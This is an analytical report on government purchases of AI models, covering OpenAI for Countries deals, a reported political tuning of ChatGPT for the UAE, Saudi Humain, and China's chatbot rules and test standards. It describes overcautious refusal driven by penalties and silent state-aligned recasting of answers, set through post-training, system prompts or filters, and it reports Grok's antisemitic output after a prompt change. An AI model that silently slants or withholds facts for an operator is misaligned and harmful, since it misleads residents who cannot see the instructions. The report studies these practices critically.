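# Government-Purchased AI Values: Sovereign AI Deals and Who Speaks for a Population

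## What a government buys when it buys a national AI model

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state controls or shapes at one or more levels: the data centres where it runs, the data it learns from, the model itself, or the model's behaviour. Governments want it to strengthen national security, grow their economies, and support their languages and cultures. Many buy it from foreign companies because only a few countries can build the most capable models.

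Governments buy very different things in these deals. One contract covers a hall full of chips, another covers chatbot accounts for students, and a third may cover a national version of a model, which a company or ministry has adapted for one country in language, curriculum, legal restrictions or political content. A national version may differ only in dialect from the global version that the company offers in most of the world. It may also differ in what it tells people about their own government. Unlike a purchase of chips, that difference raises the question of whether a government is entitled to choose the values of a machine that other people will consult.

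The word "sovereign" does little to distinguish these purchases. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) describes a "harder" notion, which requires domestic chips, data and models from end to end, and a "softer" one, which requires only some control over a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Authoritarian governments also used the older language of internet and data sovereignty to justify censorship. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) contrasts the European Union, which proposes to keep foreign cloud companies away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can switch between them. Both policies concern who runs the machines, not the content of a model's answers.

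Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, do include the model's values. They divide sovereignty into four pillars: data, computing capacity, control over models, and "normative alignment", by which they mean embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

D, C, M and N are a country's capacities on the four pillars, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and express a government planner's priorities. Normative alignment depends only on spending, as N = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent on it and a measures how well the country turns money into results. Each further dollar adds less than the one before. Whether residents hold the values in question has no effect on N. Singh and Sengupta ask earlier in the paper whose values such systems embed and with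 how much democratic legitimacy, but a planner who followed the equation could bring N close to 1 simply by paying for it. The norms pillar also combines dialect and political line in a single score, and the two need separate treatment.

### Four kinds of purchase

In a hypothetical monarchy, insulting the ruler is punishable by up to five years in prison. Courts have jailed people over social media posts, and foreign jurists have criticised the law. A resident asks a chatbot about the law on criticising the ruler. A full answer includes the relevant article of the penal code, the penalty, the court cases and the jurists' criticism.

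If the monarchy buys computing capacity inside its borders, the resident gets the same answer from a nearer machine. Such purchases are a large part of the market. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues found public information on 25 countries where the chip designer Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its ready-made data centres for AI work. Such a purchase can keep a country's data at home, but Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it often rearranges the country's dependence on American companies without ending it. Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI, quoted in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), does not cover what the model should answer. It defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks".

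A government can also buy access for its residents. More people can then ask the question, and they get the same full answer as everyone else. OpenAI mostly sells access, and its partners do not own the models. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had counted 18 projects under its OpenAI for Countries programme. About half were tied to Stargate, the company's data-centre venture, and six were devoted to education alone. Payment need not be in money; Iceland supplied language data in return for access. Access also brings in the company's default values, which the government accepts but does not set.

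Adaptation is the first purchase that changes the model's words. In February 2026 OpenAI described a pilot version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. In the monarchy, adaptation is meant to produce the dialect answer, which has the same article, cases and criticism in the language the resident speaks at home. But languages differ in what people have been free to write in them. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites studies in which Western models gave guarded answers on sensitive subjects when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had heavily shaped the available text. A developer who only wants fluency may therefore also train the model to repeat some of the government's positions.

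The last thing a government can buy is a set of restrictions or political positions, which can produce two very different answers. In the first, the chatbot gives the article and the penalty, then says it has left out information about court cases because local law requires the omission. In the second, it describes the article as a safeguard of national unity and leaves out the cases and the criticism without saying so. Both answers withhold the same facts, but a resident who reads the first knows there is something to look for elsewhere.

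OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT draw this distinction. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Where the law requires an omission, ChatGPT is supposed to say in each response what type of information was removed and why. Under these rules, the monarchy could have the dialect answer and the marked omission, but not the silent recasting. These are commitments about intended behaviour, so they need checking against ChatGPT's actual answers.

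Adaptation and political position are not always easy to separate. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, contradicted the South Korean government's stance when it said that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of the Dokdo islets, and Yew and colleagues trace Korean efforts to build national models partly to that answer. Ukraine is developing a language model that has to handle the status of Crimea and the causes of the war correctly, according to *Як Україна будує власну мовну модель та навіщо їй свій ChatGPT*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua. Supporters can describe both projects as cultural adaptation. A more useful test is whether the national and global answers, read side by side, would leave a reader with different beliefs about a contested matter. Using the Korean name for the islets would not do that, but leaving out Japan's claim would. An answer that differs in this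 way is not necessarily false. Ukraine's position on Crimea, for example, is also that of the United Nations General Assembly. The difference does mean that the government has bought a position, which someone then has to justify.

### How developers change what a model says

Developers can intervene at several points between the first training run and the text the resident reads. Ball and Hackemann's paper goes through these points in order and warns that methods for making AI safe are also useful to censors.

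The earliest is the filtering of training data. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which engineers filter with simple rules, such as lists of banned words and websites, or with a classifier, a second model that scores each page. To alter the monarchy's answer, they would remove the court reports and the jurists' criticism. A word list can remove a named trial fairly easily, but removing a viewpoint, such as doubt about whether the law is fair, takes a trained classifier. The finished model could not describe the cases unless someone supplied them in later training or in the conversation. This is the deepest change available, and it requires training a model from scratch. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not do this for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive. OpenAI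 uses post-training instead.

Post-training follows a model's initial training on a large body of text and sets how the model answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot towards answers that score well. In another, the developer writes a model constitution, a set of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own drafts. Either method could produce the silent recasting. The monarchy's supplier could recruit only annotators who admire the ruler, or it could add a sentence to the constitution, which is less work because it requires no new comparisons. Ball and Hackemann treat China's reported requirement that developers test their models on political questions as part of post-training. The change persists across conversations, but it is shallower than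 filtering. The court cases remain in the model's parameters, and further training or a cleverly built prompt may bring them out.

Once a model is running, an operator can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. One line telling the model to present the law as a safeguard of national unity might be enough. Such an instruction costs almost nothing and takes effect at once, but it can go badly wrong. Changes to the system prompt apparently caused several political shifts in Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and after an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", it gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

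Separate filters are programs that check the user's question on its way in or the model's answer on its way out, and block what they recognise as forbidden. They do not steer the model itself. *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that an output filter was responsible. Such a filter can block the account of the court cases but cannot rewrite it, so it is better suited to omission than to recasting. The omission is marked only if the operator adds a notice.

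Ball and Hackemann rate the techniques as follows, with system prompts and filters in a single category:

| Technique | Access needed | Computing cost | Expertise | Ease of change | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Pre-training pipeline | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Model weights (its parameters) | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
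| System prompts and separate filters | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

These are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements. "Superficial" describes the change to the model. Whether the silent recasting comes from a year of filtering or from a sentence an operator typed that morning makes no difference to the resident.

The access column probably matters most to a government buyer, because it determines whose consent the government needs to change the model. Meinhardt and colleagues note that OpenAI's partners cannot inspect or modify its underlying systems. A government that wants different post-training therefore needs the company's consent. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the parameters, so a ministry with enough hardware and a competent team can retrain it without asking anyone.

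### Buying for oneself and buying for others

Who reads the answers also matters. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile to support AI in public administration and train civil servants, under a non-binding memorandum that sets no investment, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026). Such a tool is for civil servants. OpenAI officials likewise described the reported version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates as being for government use. When a ministry requires its own drafting assistant to write formally and follow government policy, it is buying behaviour for itself, much as it might issue a style guide to its staff.

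A chatbot for residents is different because a ministry can give it instructions that residents don't see. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's public document about how its models should behave, explains that users and developers may steer a model's tone and even its point of view. It says that if a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the shift "transparent and legible". That is right when the person who gives the instruction also reads the answer, as when someone asks for a monarchist's account of the law. But if a ministry puts the same request into a system prompt, residents get the monarchist account without having asked for it, and usually without knowing that the ministry did.

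Whether officials or residents use a model doesn't quite determine whether the government is buying for itself or for others. A clerk who relies on a recast answer when advising a member of the public passes the recasting on. A help desk on a ministry's website can openly present the ministry's views, since visitors know whose site they are on. A general assistant that people consult about everything is a harder case, because they take its answers as information and don't know who shaped them.

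OpenAI's promise to mark omissions in each response covers only products that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. The promise would not extend to a government assistant built on an OpenAI model, though the company's general prohibitions would still apply, including those on manipulation and the erosion of participation in civic processes. Ball and Hackemann would probably call the silent recasting manipulation, since they use the word for influence that often works without anyone knowing, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI would agree.

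There are four main views on whether a government may buy a model's behaviour for other people. The first is that a government speaks for its people and may therefore set the values of a national model, much as it sets a school curriculum. The second is that citizens must first authorise those values through a procedure that gives them a real say. The third is that paying is itself wrong, because political voice, like a vote, should not be for sale. The fourth is that each person has individual rights to information and free expression that no national version of a model may override, even if most of the population would like it to.

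## The agreements on record, from Estonia to Abu Dhabi

Most of the agreements that governments have announced with AI companies supply data centres, chatbot accounts or staff training, and do not change the model's answers. The best-known exception is a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which reportedly takes account of the country's politics. Much of what the public knows about that version comes from unnamed sources. The other agreements are better documented, though mostly through announcements and press reports, since the contracts rarely become public.

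### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May as part of Stargate. It offered to help governments build data centres on their own soil, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and raise a national start-up fund with both local and OpenAI money. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. The company wanted ten national or regional projects in the first phase.

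The stated aim was to spread "democratic AI", which OpenAI defined as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were letting people choose how they work with and direct AI, having a free market, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". OpenAI presented democratic AI as an alternative to authoritarian versions of AI.

The definition has little bearing on who may customise a model. OpenAI promised a ChatGPT "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", localised in language and culture. The wording echoes Lincoln's description of government but replaces "the people" with a country's needs. Those could be the needs a ministry lists or the ones residents would list if asked, and OpenAI did not say which. It did express interest in "global democratic input" to shape AI, but as future work, not as a condition of any deal.

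The programme also has a strategic purpose. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company hoped to "lead as many countries as possible onto the U.S. rails", according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Axios also reported that the Trump administration saw such deals as a way to spread American power and counter Chinese influence. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values", although its first customer, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. "Democratic" therefore seems to describe the supplier's side in the rivalry with China at least as much as it describes the customers.

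Eleven countries had signed up to OpenAI for Countries by January 2026, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister whom OpenAI had appointed to run the programme, was then pitching it to officials at Davos. Reuters found that each deal had a different structure. In Norway and the UAE, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres and would be the centres' first customer. In South Korea, it was exploring a warning system for floods and other water disasters with the government's water authority. El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo para impulsar el uso* (2026) describes the Greek agreement as concentrating on secondary teaching and the Australian one as combining training, support for local companies and infrastructure. Singapore's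 Ministry of Digital Development and Information values its memorandum at more than S$300 million, all of it committed by OpenAI.

Nobody seems to have a settled count of the members. In November 2026 the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio counted eleven, including Chile. Reuters had given the same total ten months earlier, before Malta and Chile signed. Meinhardt and colleagues' figure of 18, from June, was for projects. The counts probably differ over whether a memorandum, a school programme or a data centre makes a country a member. The number of signatories is also a poor guide to how many governments have any influence over a model's answers.

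### Estonia, Malta and Chile

Estonia's agreement is older than the programme. In February 2025 the country arranged to bring ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities, into its secondary schools through a public-private initiative called AI Leap. The localised pilot that OpenAI described a year later went further by fitting the answers to the Estonian curriculum, which affects what pupils are taught as well as how. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, whereas official Russian accounts claim that Estonia joined voluntarily. A global version would probably also call it an occupation, and then mention the Russian claim. If the localised version left that claim out, pupils would learn the better-supported account without learning that anyone disputes it. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the pilot does this, but because such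 omissions are possible, even a well-meant school adaptation needs the side-by-side comparison of national and global answers.

In May 2026, Malta agreed to pay for its citizens to use ChatGPT Plus, the chatbot's paid tier, as Constantin reports. Citizens who complete a course get a free one-year subscription, with the same model as subscribers elsewhere. The government chose one company's product and decided who could use it, but left the model's values unchanged.

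Chile's agreement is unusually well documented, more because of the press than the government. Science minister Ximena Lincolao and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it in California in mid-November 2026. The government released a description but not the text, and Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reported that Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, had formally asked the minister for the text. El Mercurio obtained the three-page memorandum, and its account appears in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The parties will explore the use of tools such as ChatGPT Edu and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and will train civil servants and support start-ups. The memorandum does not commit Chile to any investment, minimum purchase or data centre.

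The first phase costs the state nothing, but public bodies that want specific projects later will have to pay for them, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios y abre puerta a servicios* (2026). A working group of ministry and company staff will meet monthly at first. It can recommend projects but cannot approve contracts or commit money, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026). Yeomans objected that a supplier would help define what the state needs before any tender. The government replied that the agreement is non-binding, but her objection holds, because a company without a contract can still shape later contracts, and a ministry that has trained its staff on one company's tools has a reason to keep buying them.

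Other Chilean critics worried about data and dependence. Claudia López, a researcher at Chile's national AI centre, warned that preferential treatment could create a privileged supplier that holds large amounts of citizens' data. The ministry answered that training would use only open and synthetic data. El Mercurio found that the memorandum leaves the handling of state data to future contracts. Yeomans was not reassured, because Chile has postponed its new data protection law until December 2027. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a prize-winning computer scientist, asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company that California's attorney general had just sued over alleged safety failures. Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the governing side, defended the deal, saying that public offices too often send people from desk to desk without solving their problem.

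None of these objections concerns the model's values, and El Mercurio's account doesn't mention the ministry having a say over them. That could change with the later contracts. If a Chilean agency builds an assistant for the public on an OpenAI model, somebody at the agency will have to write its system prompt and decide what it may say on contested subjects, and Congress may never hear of that decision.

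OpenAI says the Chilean agreement has the support of the US Department of Commerce's American SI Exports Program, which helps American AI firms win business abroad. The company describes itself as an "anchor partner" of the programme. US policy is not entirely consistent, however. On 20 November, three days after the announcement, President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He had not yet discussed the idea with his own team and gave no rate or timetable, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Such a tax would not affect an agreement like Chile's, which includes no data centre, but it could be a serious matter for the Gulf.

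### The UAE's data centre and national access

The UAE's arrangement with OpenAI began with electricity and chips. On 15 May 2025 its president and Trump attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the state news agency account in the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full capacity the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to an estimate in Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Times of Israel reported that the first phase would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, and OpenAI expected 200 megawatts to go live in 2026.

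The UAE will match each dollar it puts into the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for AI infrastructure in the United States, and one unnamed source told Axios that the total could reach $20 billion. The American government, which controls exports of advanced chips, also had to approve the plan. Critics feared that the chips and know-how would reach China, which has had close ties with the UAE. The argument in Washington was about who might use the chips, and Axios' account of it does not mention what answers Emirati residents would get from the models.

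War has since complicated construction. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) summarises a September Reuters report that the UAE was redesigning the single campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Work on the first phase appears to have continued. An executive at a state AI company said it "never stopped", and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished.

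The May 2025 announcement was also misunderstood. Axios reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for its entire population. OpenAI said the country would be the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people the ability to use the technology. The company later clarified that it had meant nationwide access, not free personal subscriptions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. The difference matters because a state that pays for everyone's subscription is a customer with some bargaining power over the product its residents use. If people sign up for themselves, the state is closer to a regulator that allows a foreign service to operate.

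Some of the UAE's agreements also provide for in-country processing. Under what OpenAI calls inference residency, the computation a trained model performs to answer each question, known as inference, takes place on chips inside Emirati data centres. Moving the chips doesn't change the answers, but it changes whose law applies to the building and which authorities can demand records from the people who run it. A government worried about its files passing through Virginia could reasonably want this, but it might also give residents who are worried about that government a reason to ask a chatbot fewer questions.

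### The reported Emirati version of ChatGPT

In February 2026 the news outlet Semafor published Albergotti's report that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. Some of the article's claims are much better supported than others.

OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the fine-tuned version was for the UAE government's use. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the two companies were tuning it to accommodate local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The most serious claim, that the UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, comes from only one unnamed person, who had worked on the project.

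The source was in a position to know what the customer wanted, and the remark about "political outlook" supports the source's account, although the same person may have been among those who made it. So the UAE probably did raise political content. That does not show that OpenAI agreed to it, and the parties were still working out details in February. Albergotti expected the result to be fluent in the local dialect but wrote only that it "may" come with content restrictions. OpenAI could have supplied the dialect and declined the political line, which would fit the limits on localisation that it linked from the programme's page on the day the article appeared.

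The article doesn't show that OpenAI delivered the version, either. Nine months later, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a report in Gulf News from the UAE's state news agency, WAM, described four new agreements with OpenAI. It mentioned OpenAI's GPT models running on computers in the UAE, but no separate Emirati version. The omission is weak evidence either way, because a state news agency has little reason to advertise political tuning, and the earlier project could have become part of one of the new agreements under another name. OpenAI confirmed the project but not its political aim, and these accounts don't show whether the version was delivered.

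OpenAI's statement about government use considerably narrows the problem, because residents were to keep the global version. OpenAI planned to adjust that version only where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when a restriction applied. A resident who asked about a forbidden subject would therefore see a notice, but an official who asked the same question might, if the unnamed source is right, see the government's account with no notice.

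Officials could then carry the tuning's effects into letters and school materials without knowing it. The boundary between government and public use also depends on a contract that has not been made public.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the national security adviser, chairs the customer, G42, and leads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. A request from G42 about a chatbot's politics would be hard to distinguish from a request by the ruling family, and it would come from a backer of an OpenAI shareholder.

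### The four Abu Dhabi agreements

In November 2026 Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, who watched as Emirati organisations signed the four agreements. Two of them provide tools for large organisations to use internally. ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, with the computation done inside the country. Mubadala, a sovereign investment fund, will use them to analyse investments and assess risk. Both are buying for their own staff and would have little use for a model that takes a political line.

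The third agreement involves a model more directly in decisions about the public. Abu Dhabi's government and OpenAI are translating a set of policies and regulations into a form that software can process, so that an AI system can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot, for food imports, is already in use. The system compares each importer's application with the rules and gives the official an assessment that can be traced to the governing rule. The official makes the final decision.

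In this pilot the government has plainly told the model which rules to apply, and hardly anyone would object. People can read and dispute those rules outside the model, and each result can be traced to one of them. With a tuned political answer, there is no rule for a reader to look up, and no one is named as responsible for it. The pilot's safeguard may still be incomplete, since WAM describes the traceability as being for officials and does not mention whether importers see the rule that decided their case.

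The broadest agreement is a five-year one between OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to promote AI across government, business and education. It could give students and other residents an adapted chatbot, though WAM's account mentions no adaptation. None of the four agreements has a published price. The UAE's financial ties to OpenAI may also be growing, since Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

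### State-owned models in the Gulf

A government that wants full control over a model's answers can also own the developer. The UAE has tried this for years, and G42's AI subsidiary helped release Jais, an open-weight Arabic model, in 2023. But according to Albergotti, only the United States and China can build the most capable models, so the UAE must choose between a weaker model whose values it sets freely and a stronger one whose values it has to negotiate with an American company. The reported version of ChatGPT looks like an attempt to get a stronger model while keeping some control over its values.

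Saudi Arabia has leaned further towards ownership. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 as a company of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and chairs it himself. Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that the Saudi data and AI authority had started developing, and in August 2025 released Humain Chat, a chatbot that runs on it. The company promotes the chatbot as fluent in Arabic and its dialects and knowledgeable about Islamic culture.

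Humain depends on American companies for almost all the infrastructure its model runs on. In the week Humain launched, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 of its most advanced chips for a first phase. Humain and the chip designer AMD announced plans to jointly invest up to $10 billion over five years, and Amazon's cloud division announced a joint investment with Humain of more than $5 billion. These deals cover computing capacity, so an American chip supplier could slow Humain by withholding deliveries but has no part in deciding how ALLaM describes the Saudi monarchy.

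OpenAI can refuse a request from the Emirati company G42 and point to published rules, but in Saudi Arabia the crown prince chairs the company that would have to refuse his government's request to change ALLaM. That arrangement makes political tuning easy, but only tests of the model's answers could show that it has happened.

### The agreements compared

In the table, "None reported" means the public accounts mention no change in the model's behaviour, though a contract could still provide for one.

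| Agreement | Date | Supply | Who pays | Users | Change in behaviour | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | February 2025; pilot described February 2026 | ChatGPT Edu, with a localised pilot | A public-private school programme | Secondary schools | Yes, to fit curricula and teaching methods | Announcements |
| Malta | May 2026 | A year of ChatGPT Plus after a course | Free to citizens; Constantin gives no price | Citizens | None reported | Press reports |
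| Chile | November 2026 | Training and advice, with paid projects possible later | First phase free; public bodies pay for projects | Civil servants and start-ups | None reported | Announcement and press summaries; memorandum unpublished at signing |
| UAE: Stargate | May 2025 | One-gigawatt data centre and nationwide access to ChatGPT | The UAE, with partner companies | Customers in the UAE and the wider region | None reported | Announcement |
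| UAE: version of ChatGPT | Reported February 2026 | A fine-tuned model | Not reported | The government, according to OpenAI | Dialect expected, restrictions possible; political line on one unnamed person's word | Albergotti's report |
| Abu Dhabi: four agreements | November 2026 | Models for energy, permits and investment; a five-year adoption agreement | No price published | State companies and officials; later businesses and education | The permit system applies official rules; otherwise none reported | State news agency's summary |
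| Saudi Arabia: Humain | From May 2025 | American chips and cloud services; Humain's own Arabic model | The state's wealth fund, with partner companies | Businesses and the public | A state-owned company sets it | Company announcements |

A public record would be most useful for the Emirati project, which might give a government influence over a model's answers, but that is where the record is thinnest. Emiratis have one news article about it, and the people who could confirm the article's central claim work for the two parties that negotiated the project. More is known about Chile's agreement, a three-page memorandum whose main terms are public and which gives the government no reported influence over a model's answers.

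## Laws and purchasing rules that require official values

The UAE reportedly had to negotiate with OpenAI for a model that suits its politics. A government with more power over developers can instead write its values into law or into its own rules for buying software.

Suppose the ruler of the hypothetical monarchy wants chatbots to describe the law against insulting him as a safeguard of national unity. He could require this wording in every chatbot offered to the public, require it only in the chatbots his ministries buy, or order a custom version from one company and require nothing of the others.

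| Route | Example | Who bears the cost | Whose answers change | Can the company decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to every public service | China's measures of 2023 | Developers and service providers | Everyone who uses a lawful chatbot in the country | Only by leaving the market |
| Condition on government purchases | The US order of July 2025 | Vendors, and taxpayers if vendors raise their prices | Officials, and people who use a government chatbot | Yes, by giving up government sales |
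| Order for a bespoke version | The reported Emirati ChatGPT | Usually the government that orders it | Whoever receives that version | Yes, or it can negotiate |

Under a command, a resident who dislikes one chatbot's answers gains little by switching, because its competitors must follow the same rule. The other two routes don't regulate the rest of the market, so a resident can switch unless the government also blocks the alternatives.

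### China's command to every public service

In July 2023 seven Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the country's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold "the Core Socialist Values", a list of twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. The list includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony, so it gives a developer little idea of which answers are acceptable.

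The more specific prohibitions that follow in the same article cover incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, much of which other countries also restrict. But they also cover content that harms the nation's image, which an accurate account of a government failure could do. Article 4 separately requires providers to make their services more accurate and reliable. The Measures do not specify which duty prevails when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

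The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that use a model only internally and universities that only do research are exempt. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Providers are legally responsible for what their models write, as the producers of that content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by retraining, and report the matter. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, with criminal liability in serious cases. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures", which presumably include blocking.

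The government therefore gets its values into every lawful chatbot without paying for the work. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as translation, in which the state sets political boundaries and private firms turn them into working rules. If the state punishes a company for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal, the company has a reason to refuse more than the state requires, and users lose answers that the state would have allowed.

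Some of those users live outside China. The Measures do not apply to a service in Brazil, but a Brazilian company can download an open-weight Chinese model and build a service on it. Its copy would include any restrictions the developer trained into the parameters, but not the filters on the developer's servers. Liu and colleagues could not separate trained restrictions from filters in their experiments, but they found that even open-weight Chinese models refused political requests more often when the requests concerned China.

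### The technical standard

Developers need something more precise than "core socialist values" to test against. The current reference is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so companies that ignore it take a risk. Its English translators considered it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts. Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud division and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

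The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of core socialist values and largely repeat the prohibitions in the Measures. The other 23 cover matters such as discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information, which a regulator in a democracy might also want to test.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, a developer has to examine a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer then filters everything it collects, using keywords, classifiers or human spot checks. An appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight values risks.

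The appendix describes a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the finished model. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The recommended minimum is 50 questions for each of the eight values risks, or 400 in a bank of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 with the same proportions would contain 200 values questions. A model could fail half of those and still score 90% if it made no other mistakes.

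The refusal tests are stricter. One bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, and the model must decline at least 95% of those the testers draw. Another holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The subjects in the second bank include China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

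A developer therefore cannot deal with politics just by making the model refuse. If a user asks an ordinary question about the political system, a refusal counts against the model, and so does an answer that harms the national image. The safest course is to answer as the government would. A list made up mostly of prohibitions can therefore produce state-aligned framing, in which the model answers the question but presents the matter as the government does. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, noted that an earlier Chinese standard also contained guidelines on how to answer questions about the country's political system and history.

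Users learn little about any of this from the chatbot. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to publish a service's limitations and a summary of the models behind it, but it does not require them to mark answers that leave something out. OpenAI has promised to mark such answers in ChatGPT.

### The reported figures for testing

Accounts of Chinese censorship often give much larger numbers of test questions than the standard does. Ball and Hackemann write that the CAC reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. Roughly half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

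These figures come from one Wall Street Journal article by Lin, published on 16 July 2024. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes the passage in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). Lin attributed the range for test questions to "people familiar with the matter" and gave no separate source for the figure on prompts that a model must decline. Later works that repeat the figures add no evidence for them.

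The reported ranges are 10 to 35 times the standard's minimum for test questions and 10 to 20 times its minimum for refusals. They could still be accurate, because the standard sets only minimums and took effect more than a year after the article appeared. Officials may have demanded more in private than they later put in writing, or companies may have prepared far more than they needed because failure would delay a launch. The standard supports the article's general account of large test banks and compulsory refusals, but the specific numbers depend on Lin's unnamed sources.

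Separate evidence indicates that officials test the models themselves. A day after Lin's article, the Financial Times cited several people involved in reporting that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a government review, according to the extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024), a Euronews report on the same review, adds that the models had to answer questions about President Xi Jinping. A reader's comment on the first Language Log post reproduces some questions that Fudan University wrote for testing models. One is a request for five attention-grabbing Twitter topics about US-Taiwan cooperation, and another is about how to express support for Hong Kong's autonomy through a political seminar.

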